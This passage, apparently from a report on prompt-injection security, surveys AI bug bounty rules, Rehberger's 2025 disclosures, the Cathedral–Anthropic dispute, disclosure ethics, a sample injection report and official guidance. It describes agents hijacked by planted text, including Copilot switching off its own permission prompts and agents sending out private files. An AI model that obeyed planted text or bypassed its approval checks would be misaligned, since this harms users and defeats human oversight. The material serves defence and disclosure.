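A bounty programme's rules show which flaws a company treats as reportable in practice. The table compares OpenAI's safety bounty rules (OpenAI, 2026), the rules Anthropic published on HackerOne in May 2026, Google's rules from October 2025, and the rules of Microsoft's programmes.

| | Qualifies | Excluded | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Injection by a third party that makes an agent act harmfully or leak data at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns | Up to $7,500 |
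| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email | $100 for a report that leads to a warning in the documentation |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems in themselves | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
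| Microsoft | Injection that exposes other people's data or takes privileged actions | Injection that affects only the attacker | Highest for critical injections that need no action by the user |

Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives OpenAI's maximum reward, and Cyber Security News describes how Microsoft ranks its rewards. Anthropic also runs an invitation-only programme that pays up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Bug Bounty for AI Safety Defenses*.

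Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections as out of scope for Google's AI bug bounty, but Google does pay for unauthorised actions and stolen data, which are often the goal of an injection. A researcher who uses an injection to change a victim's account in Gmail could earn the top reward, while one who only gets Gemini to repeat a planted phrase earns nothing. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a $15,000 limit for the same kind of attack on less central products, such as the coding agent Jules.

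Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its existing severity rules so that researchers and its own engineers could discuss a report in the same terms. Prompt injection comes under "inference manipulation", which covers attacks on a model's response that leave the model unchanged. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out when it rates severity.

All these companies except Microsoft explicitly exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public programmes. Brown and Jaycox give three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. The number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite. It is also hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.

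Duplicate reports are also a problem for prompt injection. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If the cause were the model's inability to separate instructions from data, nearly every injection after the first would be a duplicate. Anthropic avoids this by rewarding flaws in code, but something similar has happened with Claude Code, its coding agent. In May 2026, the company was working on a broader fix for ways to bypass the agent's permission prompts. It still welcomed new reports of bypasses, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covered them.

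Anthropic's bounty policy also lists behaviour that the company does not regard as a flaw. For example, a user can let Claude Code edit every file in a folder without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic considers the user who turned this setting on responsible for the result. The list saves researchers wasted work, and users who read it learn about a risk they have to manage themselves.

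OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easy to check, since an attack that meets it will nearly always work at least once in five attempts. But an attack that works 10% of the time doesn't meet the threshold, even though it would hijack about a hundred of every thousand agents that read it. OpenAI may reward other reports case by case if they show a direct path to harm and a specific remedy.

Companies have a practical reason to set strict entry rules, since checking a bad report takes time. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google stopped accepting product reports to its bounty for open-source software after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Anthropic closes AI-written reports that are only theoretical and requires a working demonstration. Strict rules do not necessarily mean that AI bounties receive worse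 reports than other programmes. In the first year of Google's AI bounty, about one in six of more than 140 reports led to a product change, a rate similar to that of its other programmes.

Smaller companies often offer researchers less. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. It adds that AI flaws often involve probabilistic behaviour and fall outside the threats that older policies anticipated.

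### Rehberger's August 2025 disclosures

In August 2025 Rehberger published a flaw in an AI product almost every day, in a series he called the Month of AI Bugs. Most of the products were coding agents. He had reported the flaws privately beforehand, so the series also tested how different companies would respond to much the same problem.

Some companies handled the reports as they would those of any other security flaw. GitHub Copilot could change its own settings to stop asking for permission, which let a planted instruction run commands on a programmer's computer. Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE number and patched it that month. Claude Code had run a few apparently harmless commands without approval, which an attacker could use to send data out. That flaw, which Anthropic had already fixed in June, also received a CVE number.

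Other companies acknowledged a report and then went quiet. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had not told Rehberger of a fix more than 120 days after he reported several flaws, so he published them. The deadline still served its usual purpose here, because Cognition could have restricted what Devin could do even though it could not fix the model, and users could protect themselves only once they knew about the problem.

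These responses support the distinction between product flaws and a model's susceptibility. The repairs that lasted changed permissions or blocked routes by which data could leave, and a company could make them within weeks. But Rehberger kept finding similar mistakes in one product after another, and cataloguing flaws separately does little to prevent that.

### Safe harbour and a common reporting system

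A researcher who tests an AI system may break its terms of service, and perhaps a law against unauthorised access to computers. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith under stated rules.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy. Researchers must take no more data than they need to prove a flaw, avoid reading private communications, and stay out of other people's accounts. They must also wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about the flaw. The company says it supports the right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for itself. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith.

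The promise has gaps for people who study jailbreaks. It protects vulnerability research under a policy that excludes jailbreaks, and it covers legal action but doesn't mention suspended accounts. A researcher's attempts to bypass a model's safeguards may look exactly like the misuse that the company's monitoring is meant to catch. The promise also cannot bind other companies. OpenAI, for instance, requires researchers who test an agent's connections to outside tools to follow those third parties' terms.

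*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes to this system. Researchers would use a standard report form for AI flaws and follow shared rules of conduct. Developers would open disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security flaws and offer researchers a legal safe harbour. New infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw affects, because the same attack often works on several companies' models.

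Developers have since adopted parts of this, though not necessarily because of the paper. OpenAI's safety bounty covers harmful behaviour that isn't a security vulnerability, which is a step towards a broader scope. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Reports are still far from uniform, because each company sets its own conditions and decides for itself what counts as reproducible.

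Developers have made the least progress on sharing reports with each other. Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but someone with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models will generally have to send five reports under five sets of rules. A central channel would save researchers effort and warn developers sooner. It would also hold a collection of working attacks that thieves would want, and a competitor could learn a great deal from reports about another company's products. Those risks are reasons to restrict access, and they help explain why companies have been slow to build such a channel.

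### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a disagreement over a bounty programme became public. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to enter some of Anthropic's business systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited third-party software for sales, personnel and administration. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. The disagreement concerned rules that also govern people who report prompt injection attacks on Claude, though this was not such an attack.

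Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained limited access and said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some bounty rules, and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, Cognition's security chief, read Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

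Both companies could be partly right, because a researcher can find a serious flaw and still collect more data than is needed to prove it. The standard in Anthropic's May policy was the minimum data "reasonably" needed to prove a vulnerability. Reading one salary record might prove access to a personnel system, but it would not show how far an attacker could go from there, which Cathedral wanted to demonstrate. Without the full logs, outsiders cannot judge whether Cathedral exceeded that standard.

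The dispute exposes a weakness in letting the tested company alone interpret its safe harbour. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the intrusion, and Cathedral, which sells security tools, had an interest in exaggerating it. An independent body that could examine the logs in confidence would be better placed to judge the dispute. Clearer limits would also help, such as how many records a researcher may open and when to stop and call the company.

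### Whether to publish an attack that nobody can patch

Publishing an ordinary flaw helps attackers, but users can protect themselves by installing the patch. If there is no patch, attackers may gain more than defenders. The case against publishing is strongest for a universal jailbreak that helps with weapons, because copying it takes almost no skill and only the developer can respond. The developer can retrain its safeguards or block accounts after a private report.

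Even a report without the attack text can help an attacker, who learns that the search is worthwhile and roughly where to look.

Nasr and colleagues faced this choice when they published methods that broke twelve defences. They admitted that others could misuse their attack program, but argued that silence would be more dangerous because, without strong public tests, developers would go on releasing defences that only looked robust. They said publication would let researchers expose weaknesses before real attackers used them, and would raise the standard for later tests.

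Their argument works well for defences that customers rely on. A company that connected an agent to its payroll because it trusted a detector can disconnect the agent once it learns that the detector fails. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to when a flaw is easy to find. Preamble privately reported the flaw in GPT-3 to OpenAI in 2022. Other people found it within months, and meanwhile developers kept building products without a warning.

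The argument is weaker when used to defend publishing everything. Developers need to know that an adaptive attack beats a detector, but most of them do not need a working attack to copy. Nasr and colleagues described their methods in detail but truncated many of the example attacks. They also told the companies whose models they used about the purpose and scope of their public competition.

When and what a researcher publishes should depend on who can act on the information. If a flaw affects one product and the company can fix it, the researcher can follow the normal procedure and publish after the fix or the deadline. If a type of injection affects many agents, waiting for a fix would delay publication indefinitely. The researcher can instead set a deadline that gives companies time to remove their agents' access to sensitive tools, then publish so that everyone else knows to do the same.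 For a jailbreak that gets a model to give dangerous help, the researcher can publish that it exists, which models it affects and how often it works, but share its text only with developers and trusted testers.

Companies may be tempted to use this caution to hide embarrassing results. Google's stated position, "we buy bugs, not silence", is a useful safeguard. Brown and Jaycox explain that Google requires reasonable notice before it pays a reward but does not try to control what researchers disclose afterwards.

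### What a useful report contains

A report of an ordinary flaw can simply show that the fault occurs. When success is a matter of probability, the reader also needs to know how often it occurs and under what conditions. A report on Nina's email assistant, for example, might include these details:

```
Product       Assistant, web version; model name and build as displayed
Date          3 March, 14:00 to 16:00 UTC
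Settings      Extended reasoning on; mail and file search connected;
              no approval needed before sending
Start         New conversation for every attempt; memory off
Access        Attacker can send Nina one email
Attempts      100 with the planted text; 100 with it removed
Successes     60 with the planted text; 0 with it removed
Consequence   Assistant sends a private file to an outside address;
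              Nina sees no warning
Selection     Best of 12 wordings, then tested again from the start
```

A report should include the test date, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. It should list the settings and connected tools, because the same model may be harmless without file search. It should also state exactly what the user asked, since a vague request can give planted text more influence. The company needs the full attack text and logs, which the researcher can send privately and leave out of the public version.

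A success rate is more reliable when it comes from more attempts. Six successes in ten attempts and sixty in a hundred are both 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is 31% to 83% for the first result and 50% to 69% for the second. Only the larger test gives reasonable evidence that the attack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold. The attempts without planted text rule out the possibility that the assistant sends files to strangers anyway.

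Researchers should also report the wordings that failed. If they try twelve wordings ten times each and report only the best result, luck will tend to inflate the reported success rate. Testing the chosen wording on fresh attempts removes this bias.

The harm an attack causes often matters more to the company than how often the attack succeeds. An assistant that prints a planted word 90% of the time may not need urgent repair, but one that sends out payroll files 5% of the time does. A good report therefore identifies the permission or outbound channel that made the harm possible, so the company can block it without waiting for a better model.

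The same details let the researcher check the repair. If the company retrained the model, the old text could fail a hundred times and still have a success rate of up to about 3%, and a reworded attack may succeed much more often, so the researcher should also try new wordings. If the company instead blocked the assistant from writing to unapproved addresses, the researcher can test whether any message reaches one, even when the model has been fooled.

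## How official guidance and standards took shape

A disclosure report helps the company whose product has the flaw. Developers of other products rely on general guidance, which began with blog posts and research papers and later spread to risk lists, codes of practice and technical standards. Several of these documents now tell developers to expect that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Very little of this advice is legally binding. Much of it lists both measures that still work after an attacker has fooled the model and measures that don't.

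### The first lists and catalogues

OWASP published the first version of its Top 10 for LLM applications on 1 August 2023, less than a year after Willison named prompt injection. Practitioners write the list and vote on its order, and prompt injection has come first in every edition. OWASP describes the list as a "standard awareness document". It covers the risks developers should worry about and leaves the choice of response to them.

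In the next major edition, published in November 2024, OWASP (2024) conceded that it was "unclear if there are fool-proof methods" of preventing injection. It suggested seven measures:

1. Use the system prompt to limit the model's role, and tell it to ignore attempts to change its instructions.
2. Specify the format of the output and check it with ordinary code.
3. Filter inputs and outputs.
4. Give the model the least privilege it needs.
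5. Require human approval for high-risk actions.
6. Separate and label untrusted content.
7. Test the system with simulated attacks.

OWASP did not say which of these defences protect most. A developer who follows the list in order starts by giving the model an instruction, which barely helped in Microsoft's spotlighting tests, and doesn't get to least privilege until the fourth item.

MITRE ATLAS and a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, are mainly reference works. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, launched ATLAS in 2021. ATLAS gives each attack technique, including direct and indirect injection, an identifier that people can use in both incident reports and monitoring tools. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning first covered language models in detail in January 2024, and the current edition dates from March 2025. It advises designers to assume that injection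 is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. NIST started work on standards for agents later, requesting public comments on securing agents in January 2026 and launching a standards initiative the following month.

### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles, covering a system's life from design to disposal, and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. The code is voluntary, but developers and operators who choose to follow it must apply least privilege when an AI system connects to other systems, granting only the permissions it needs and assessing the risk of each.

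The government had always planned to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing. ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. That December it completed a successor, EN 304 223, which has the higher status of a European Standard. An ETSI committee can approve a specification by itself, but national standards bodies must also approve a European Standard, then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

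The content of the guidance changed much less than its status. A short principle about permissions can stay valid for years while models and attacks change. But developers still have to do the hard part, working out which permissions an email assistant needs.

### OWASP's separate list for agents

OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for agentic applications on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of the first risk, "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects the agent to a new objective.

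Injection can also cause several of the other nine risks. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attacker who plants a false entry in an agent's memory. The agent later tells a finance employee that a supplier's payment has passed the company's checks, and the employee approves a fraudulent transfer. That attack involves both "memory and context poisoning" and "human-agent trust exploitation". The list helps a company imagine the different kinds of damage, but a company that treats the ten risks as separate may miss that one planted sentence can trigger several of them.

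### What the NCSC recommended

David C's post of 8 December 2025, which also criticised the comparison with SQL injection, is the clearest official advice on which defences matter most. He arranged his recommendations under four headings and aligned them with ETSI's specification:

- Developers and the people responsible for the risk should know that injection will remain a residual risk, which no product or appliance can remove.
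- Designers should concentrate on limits outside the model. He calls understanding that an LLM is inherently confusable the most important step in design.
- Developers can make attacks harder, for example by marking outside text.
- Operators should log enough to spot an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output.

The post links to Willison's 2022 blog post, his exchange on X about dropping privileges, and four research papers, including the study that broke twelve defences and the two that describe CaMeL and the six design patterns. CaMeL dates from March 2025 and the design patterns from June, so both ideas appeared in a national agency's advice within nine months, which is less time than formal standards usually take.

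The NCSC's blog post appeared quickly, but it has less authority than formal guidance. It is one technical director's argument and contains phrases such as "I'd argue". A company could ignore it without breaching any rule.

### The same experts behind several documents

Many of the same people work on these documents. Sotiropoulos helped found OWASP's LLM list and co-leads its agent list. He also wrote the guide to implementing the UK code, which ETSI has since added to its own documents. The expert board that reviewed the agent list included Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on adversarial AI, and OWASP consulted the NCSC. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate 384-page guide, claims to have shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act.

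This overlap spreads good ideas quickly and keeps the vocabulary fairly consistent. But agreement between five documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same small group may have contributed to all five. If that group overrates a control, the mistake can pass from one document to the next without anyone testing the control.

Some official advice has developed separately from this group. The UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes jailbreaking as an attempt to gain access to a model's "internal workings", but jailbreaks do not require such access. It recommends monitoring all data, sanitising responses and testing continuously, but does not mention restricting what the model can access. Two parts of the British government have therefore published quite different advice on the same problem, three months apart.

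### The six-agency guide

The most prominent official guidance on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. It covers many risks besides injection, including stolen credentials, deceptive behaviour by agents and errors that spread from one agent to another.

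The agencies' main advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a simpler tool might do the job or they might be able to drop the task. Nina's email assistant would not meet the requirement for non-sensitive tasks, however well her employer configured it, because it reads private correspondence and can search files that include the payroll.

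The agencies are cautious because security tools for agents have gaps, the relevant standards are immature, and tests of agents are unreliable. Small changes in wording can alter test results, and the tests only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies say this makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until standards and tests mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency.

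These priorities lead to different controls for different actions. Nina's employer could make deletion reversible by keeping deleted mail for 30 days. But the employer could not retrieve a payroll file from a stranger's inbox, so it would have to limit that risk in advance by restricting which files the assistant can open or whom the assistant can write to. Both controls make the assistant somewhat less convenient, and the agencies advise accepting that.

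The guide is less consistent about which tasks organisations may give agents. Its introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, but its conclusion advises organisations to begin with such tasks and expand gradually. It also recommends controls for "high stakes actions", which the introduction would rule out. The agencies probably expect many organisations to give agents riskier tasks than the guide advises.

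The Australian Signals Directorate's next statement came in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It encouraged organisations to continue adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It referred readers back to the May guide but now treated low-risk uses as a starting point, so companies with very different agents could each cite the directorate to justify their choices.

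### A hundred measures with little ranking

The guide contains more than 100 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. They rely on quite different things to work:

| Measure | What it relies on | Effect once an attacker has fooled the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent an order of priority for instructions | The agent's own model | None, because the agent is already disobeying it |
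| Filter inputs for injections | Usually another model | None, because the text has already got through |
| Have a second agent check new tasks against policy | Another model | Helps unless the attacker fools that model too |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | A person | Helps if the person notices the problem |
| Restrict the agent to approved tools and narrow permissions | Ordinary code | Blocks everything outside those limits |
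| Stop agents from changing their own logs | Ordinary code | Preserves the evidence but does not prevent the harm |

David C would give most weight to narrow permissions and other limits in ordinary code. The agencies, including the NCSC, do not contradict him. They acknowledge that input controls, including injection filters, can only "partially mitigate" common risks. They also say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval.

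But the bullet points do not reflect these priorities. Injection filters appear among the measures for developers, well before the detailed advice on limiting privileges, which is in the last group of measures for operators. The agencies also want agents to consider how trustworthy a data source is in their decisions, although injection corrupts that very judgement. A large bank can work through the whole list, but a company with two developers will have to choose, and is likely to pick something it can buy or switch on quickly, such as a filter.

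The directorate's July statement is easier to use. Its eight main measures start with minimum permissions and human approval for sensitive actions. None is an injection filter, though the text below them mentions securing user inputs.

The guide's reading list has a similar problem. It links to both OWASP lists, ATLAS, the UK code, ETSI's EN 304 223 and NIST, but not to David C's post or to the research on CaMeL and other designs. A developer who follows its links will find many descriptions of risks and relatively little about how to build an agent that withstands them. The agencies warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for LLMs may miss attacks specific to agents.

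Such references also go out of date quickly. OWASP replaced its 2025 list three months after the guide appeared, and in November 2026 it published a second version of its guide to securing agentic applications.

### OWASP's 2026 list and the missing incidents

The 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications came out in early August. For the first time, OWASP compared its contributors' votes with incident records. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter.

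Prompt injection stayed first only because of the votes. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports, it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. A simplified version of the calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 for votes (*v*) and for incidents (*i*), and

overall score = 0.75*v* + 0.25*i*

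A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents scores 0.75. A risk with the most incidents would need a vote score above 0.67 to rank above it. Misinformation had many incidents but few votes, nearly the opposite of injection, and it rose only from ninth to seventh.

OWASP attributes the gap for injection to a "defense effect", arguing that security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or if many injections went unrecorded. Bounty programmes usually exclude injection unless it causes further harm, and victims may see no trace of a theft from a hosted service. Databases may also classify a recorded leak by its consequence, such as disclosure of sensitive information, rather than as injection. To separate these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many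 attacks companies faced and how many they blocked.

"Excessive agency", which covers agents with more tools, permissions or autonomy than they need, rose from sixth to third. According to Invicti, votes and incidents agreed most clearly on this category. Its ranking supports David C's emphasis on privileges better than injection's first place does, because it reflects recorded harm as well as expert opinion.

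OWASP's advice changed more than the order of its list. In 2024 its first suggestion was an instruction to the model. In 2026 the project's leaders told developers to stop trying to make the model impossible to fool, and to design the surrounding system so that a successful attack does no serious damage. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from another vendor, Mend.io, describes this as a change in the job itself. It adds that the new job is hard in practice because a company cannot restrict agents it does not know about, and few large companies have a reliable list of the AI components that can act on their systems.

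The ranking can still mislead a developer who reads it as an order of urgency, because a lower-ranked risk with a dependable fix may deserve attention before a higher-ranked risk that has none. "Improper output handling" fell from fifth place to last, even though it now covers software that automatically loads images or other resources named in a model's output. Data has repeatedly been stolen from AI assistants by that route, and companies have been able to close it.

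### Which parts are binding

None of the main documents creates a legal duty for companies in general:

| Document | First version and latest | Written by | Status | Position on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | August 2023; August 2026 | Volunteer experts | Advice | The top risk; design for a model that attackers will fool |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2021; updated regularly | MITRE and contributors | Reference catalogue | Describes direct and indirect techniques |
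| NIST taxonomy | January 2024; March 2025 | NIST and outside researchers | Reference | Assume it is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text |
| UK code of practice | January 2025 | UK government | Voluntary | A distinctive AI risk; grant only necessary permissions |
| ETSI TS 104 223, then EN 304 223 | April 2025; December 2025 | ETSI | Voluntary for companies | Carries over the UK code's approach |
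| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | December 2025 | Volunteer experts | Advice | The main example of a hijacked goal |
| NCSC post | December 2025 | David C | Advice | A residual risk; put limits outside the model |
| Six-agency guide | May 2026 | Agencies of five countries | Advice | An inherited risk; filters help only partly |

A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract, for example when a hospital requires its software supplier to comply with EN 304 223. A law can also refer to a standard. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow officially recognised standards are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, and the standard that OWASP claims to have influenced is meant to specify how. This requirement does not cover most email assistants,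 because they are not high-risk systems under the Act.

Other binding rules apply to injection only in part. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, describes this duty as "aimed elsewhere". An attack like EchoLeak could trigger a report if criminals used it against a covered product, but a company does not have to report merely giving its agent far too much access.

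Data protection law covers more cases. European companies must take "appropriate" measures to protect personal data, whatever technology they use. If Nina's assistant leaked the payroll, a regulator could ask whether her employer's precautions were appropriate, and might consult the voluntary guidance to decide. This is probably the most important way such guidance gains legal force before anyone has a fix.

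### Guidance as evidence of negligence

Courts can use published guidance in a similar way when a victim sues. *AI Insights* calls failing to protect users adequately a "breach of duty", but it cites no law, and the phrase does not settle what a court would require. In the US, one well-known test comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

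*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose Nina's employer expects 500 malicious emails a year, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a leak that costs £200,000. It should then expect one leak a year, for a loss of £200,000. If checking every message to a new address cost £15,000 in staff time and prevented half the leaks, it would reduce the expected loss by £100,000, so omitting the check would be hard to defend.

The guidance makes it hard for the employer to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack or known of a suitable precaution. It is much less useful for estimating *P*, because attack success rates vary so much with the attacker. The employer might cite a test in which only 0.02% of attacks succeeded. At that rate, the same check would save only £10,000, which is less than it costs.

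Following common practice may not be enough of a defence either. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, a company whose competitors all rely on injection filters could still be negligent if it could cheaply have restricted its agent's access. The company also cannot pass the blame to the six agencies, because their guide disclaims liability for any loss from relying on it.

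### Budgets and minimum standards

Guidance can also help before anything goes wrong. A security manager who wants to remove an assistant's access to shared files has to persuade colleagues who like the feature. A warning from six government agencies is more persuasive than a blog post, even a more specific one. Guidance can also justify spending on work that produces no visible feature, such as separate accounts for each agent or better logs.

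An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list links each of the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's. This makes it easier for companies with established compliance programmes to add prompt injection to their existing risk registers instead of creating a separate process. The six agencies likewise advise organisations to manage AI security within their ordinary cyber security arrangements.

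A common minimum standard is especially useful to buyers. A hospital may be unable to judge whether an agent's design is sound, but it can ask whether the supplier limits permissions, keeps logs and tests against attacks. Suppliers that do none of these would lose business. Better suppliers would gain only if buyers ask questions that distinguish them from the rest, since almost any supplier can truthfully say that it filters inputs.

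Companies that sell AI security products also support the guidance. When OWASP (2026) announced the new list, it named F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. OWASP also runs a directory of AI security products. Vendors contribute expertise, and the 2026 advice undercuts any vendor's claim that it can make a model impossible to fool. But vendors have little reason to push for a shorter list or for advice against deploying an agent.

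### When compliance is mistaken for protection

A checklist can make a weak system look better than a safer one. Suppose a company installs an injection filter, adds a warning to the system prompt, logs every tool call and trains its staff. It can tick four boxes, but its assistant can still send the payroll to a stranger. Another company that only blocks its assistant's access to the payroll would tick one box, even though it has made that theft impossible.

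The lists also include controls with little published evidence of how they perform against attackers. For example, the six agencies recommend requiring several agents to agree before moderately important actions. As with combined detectors, this adds little if the same planted text fools every agent. The guide does not specify that the agents should use different models or see different information, which could matter more than the number of agents.

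An assessment can go out of date even if the checklist stays the same. *AI Insights* warns that safeguards rarely transfer fully between versions of a model or between suppliers. A filter that worked well with one version may miss attacks on the next, while a rule that blocks messages to unknown addresses does not depend on the model. A company could therefore make a checklist more useful by also recording when someone last tried to break each control and whether the control still works if the model obeys the attacker.

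## How the knowledge reaches developers and users

Official guidance helps only the people who read it and understand the problem it addresses. In December 2025 David C wrote that, based on his conversations with other security professionals, even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well. He also wrote that some courses on building AI systems still leave it out. Developers also learn from blogs, games and suppliers' documentation, which don't all teach the same thing.

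### Blogs and talks

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from personal blogs. Willison named prompt injection on his, and Rehberger used his to publish flaws in one coding agent after another. Within days of a discovery, a blogger can show it working against a real product, long before a course can add a module.

One idea from a blog has entered professional training almost unchanged. In 2025, Willison described the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the SANS Institute, a large provider of security training, and Amazon's cloud business AWS now warn companies about the same combination. The idea probably spread this way because it is short and developers can check it against a list of an agent's tools. But blogs mostly reach people who already follow the subject.

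### Hacking games

Games reach a wider audience. In Gandalf, which the security company Lakera launched in 2023, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The first level has no defence. Later levels add an instruction to keep the password secret, then filters on the reply and on the player's message. In HackAPrompt, the competition that Schulhoff ran, contestants had to make a model print a set phrase despite the developer's instructions.

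Players quickly learn that a model can be made to break its instructions, but they learn less about design. In both games the attacker is the person typing, so a player can finish without encountering indirect injection. Gandalf's levels also present defence as a matter of adding filters. The dependable defence would be to leave the password out of the prompt, but the game requires it to be there. The format also suits Lakera's business, because the company sells a detector and learns from the players' attempts. Lakera has since released a version in which players attack mock agents, which is closer to the problem that developers of email assistants face.

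### Courses and professional training

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a university course in which students attack a review site with prompt injection and get applications to leak their prompts. They then plant text in a collection of documents that an agent searches. When a user asks the agent about Bulbasaur, a Pokémon character, it retrieves the planted text, which gets it to run a command on the computer.

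The user in this exercise asks an innocent question, and the damage depends on a tool for running commands. Without that tool, the document could only spoil an answer about Bulbasaur. The exercise can therefore show students why privileges matter, which is difficult to learn from a game about passwords.

*InjectLab* (2025) proposes a catalogue of attack techniques with a command-line tool that instructors can use in workshop demonstrations. It is also meant for staff who monitor chatbots. An engineer who sees repeated questions about a chatbot's instructions could look up the pattern and write an alert for it. This is useful training for monitoring, though an attacker might avoid the alert by rewording the questions.

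The guidance from SANS and AWS is for companies that already have agents running or in development. Its main advice is to apply the user's permissions when the agent searches for data, and to filter the results before the model sees them. An employee's agent should not be able to retrieve a record that the employee cannot open in the company's ordinary software.

That rule alone would not protect Nina's payroll file. Nina is allowed to read it, so her assistant could still retrieve it and send it to the stranger. The trifecta rule covers this case by removing either the assistant's ability to write to strangers or its access to mail from them. A developer who remembers only the first half of the guidance would not guard against this attack.

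The guidance also tells companies to collect at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning their alerts, starting with the riskiest agents. Pogorelec points out that those agents keep running during the month. AWS sells monitoring products, so it has a commercial interest in this part of the advice.

### Documentation that disagrees

Developers read suppliers' documentation while they are building something, when they are most likely to act on it. But suppliers can give opposite advice. Salesforce recommends random markers and repeating the trusted instruction, both of which leave the decision to the model. SANS and AWS insist in their guidance that "the model is never the control". Microsoft's security response team recommends isolating untrusted input and using fixed rules to block data from leaving, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt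 Injection?* (2026).

These measures can work together, but a developer who reads only the page about markers may follow it correctly and wrongly believe that no other measures are needed.

### Measuring what developers know

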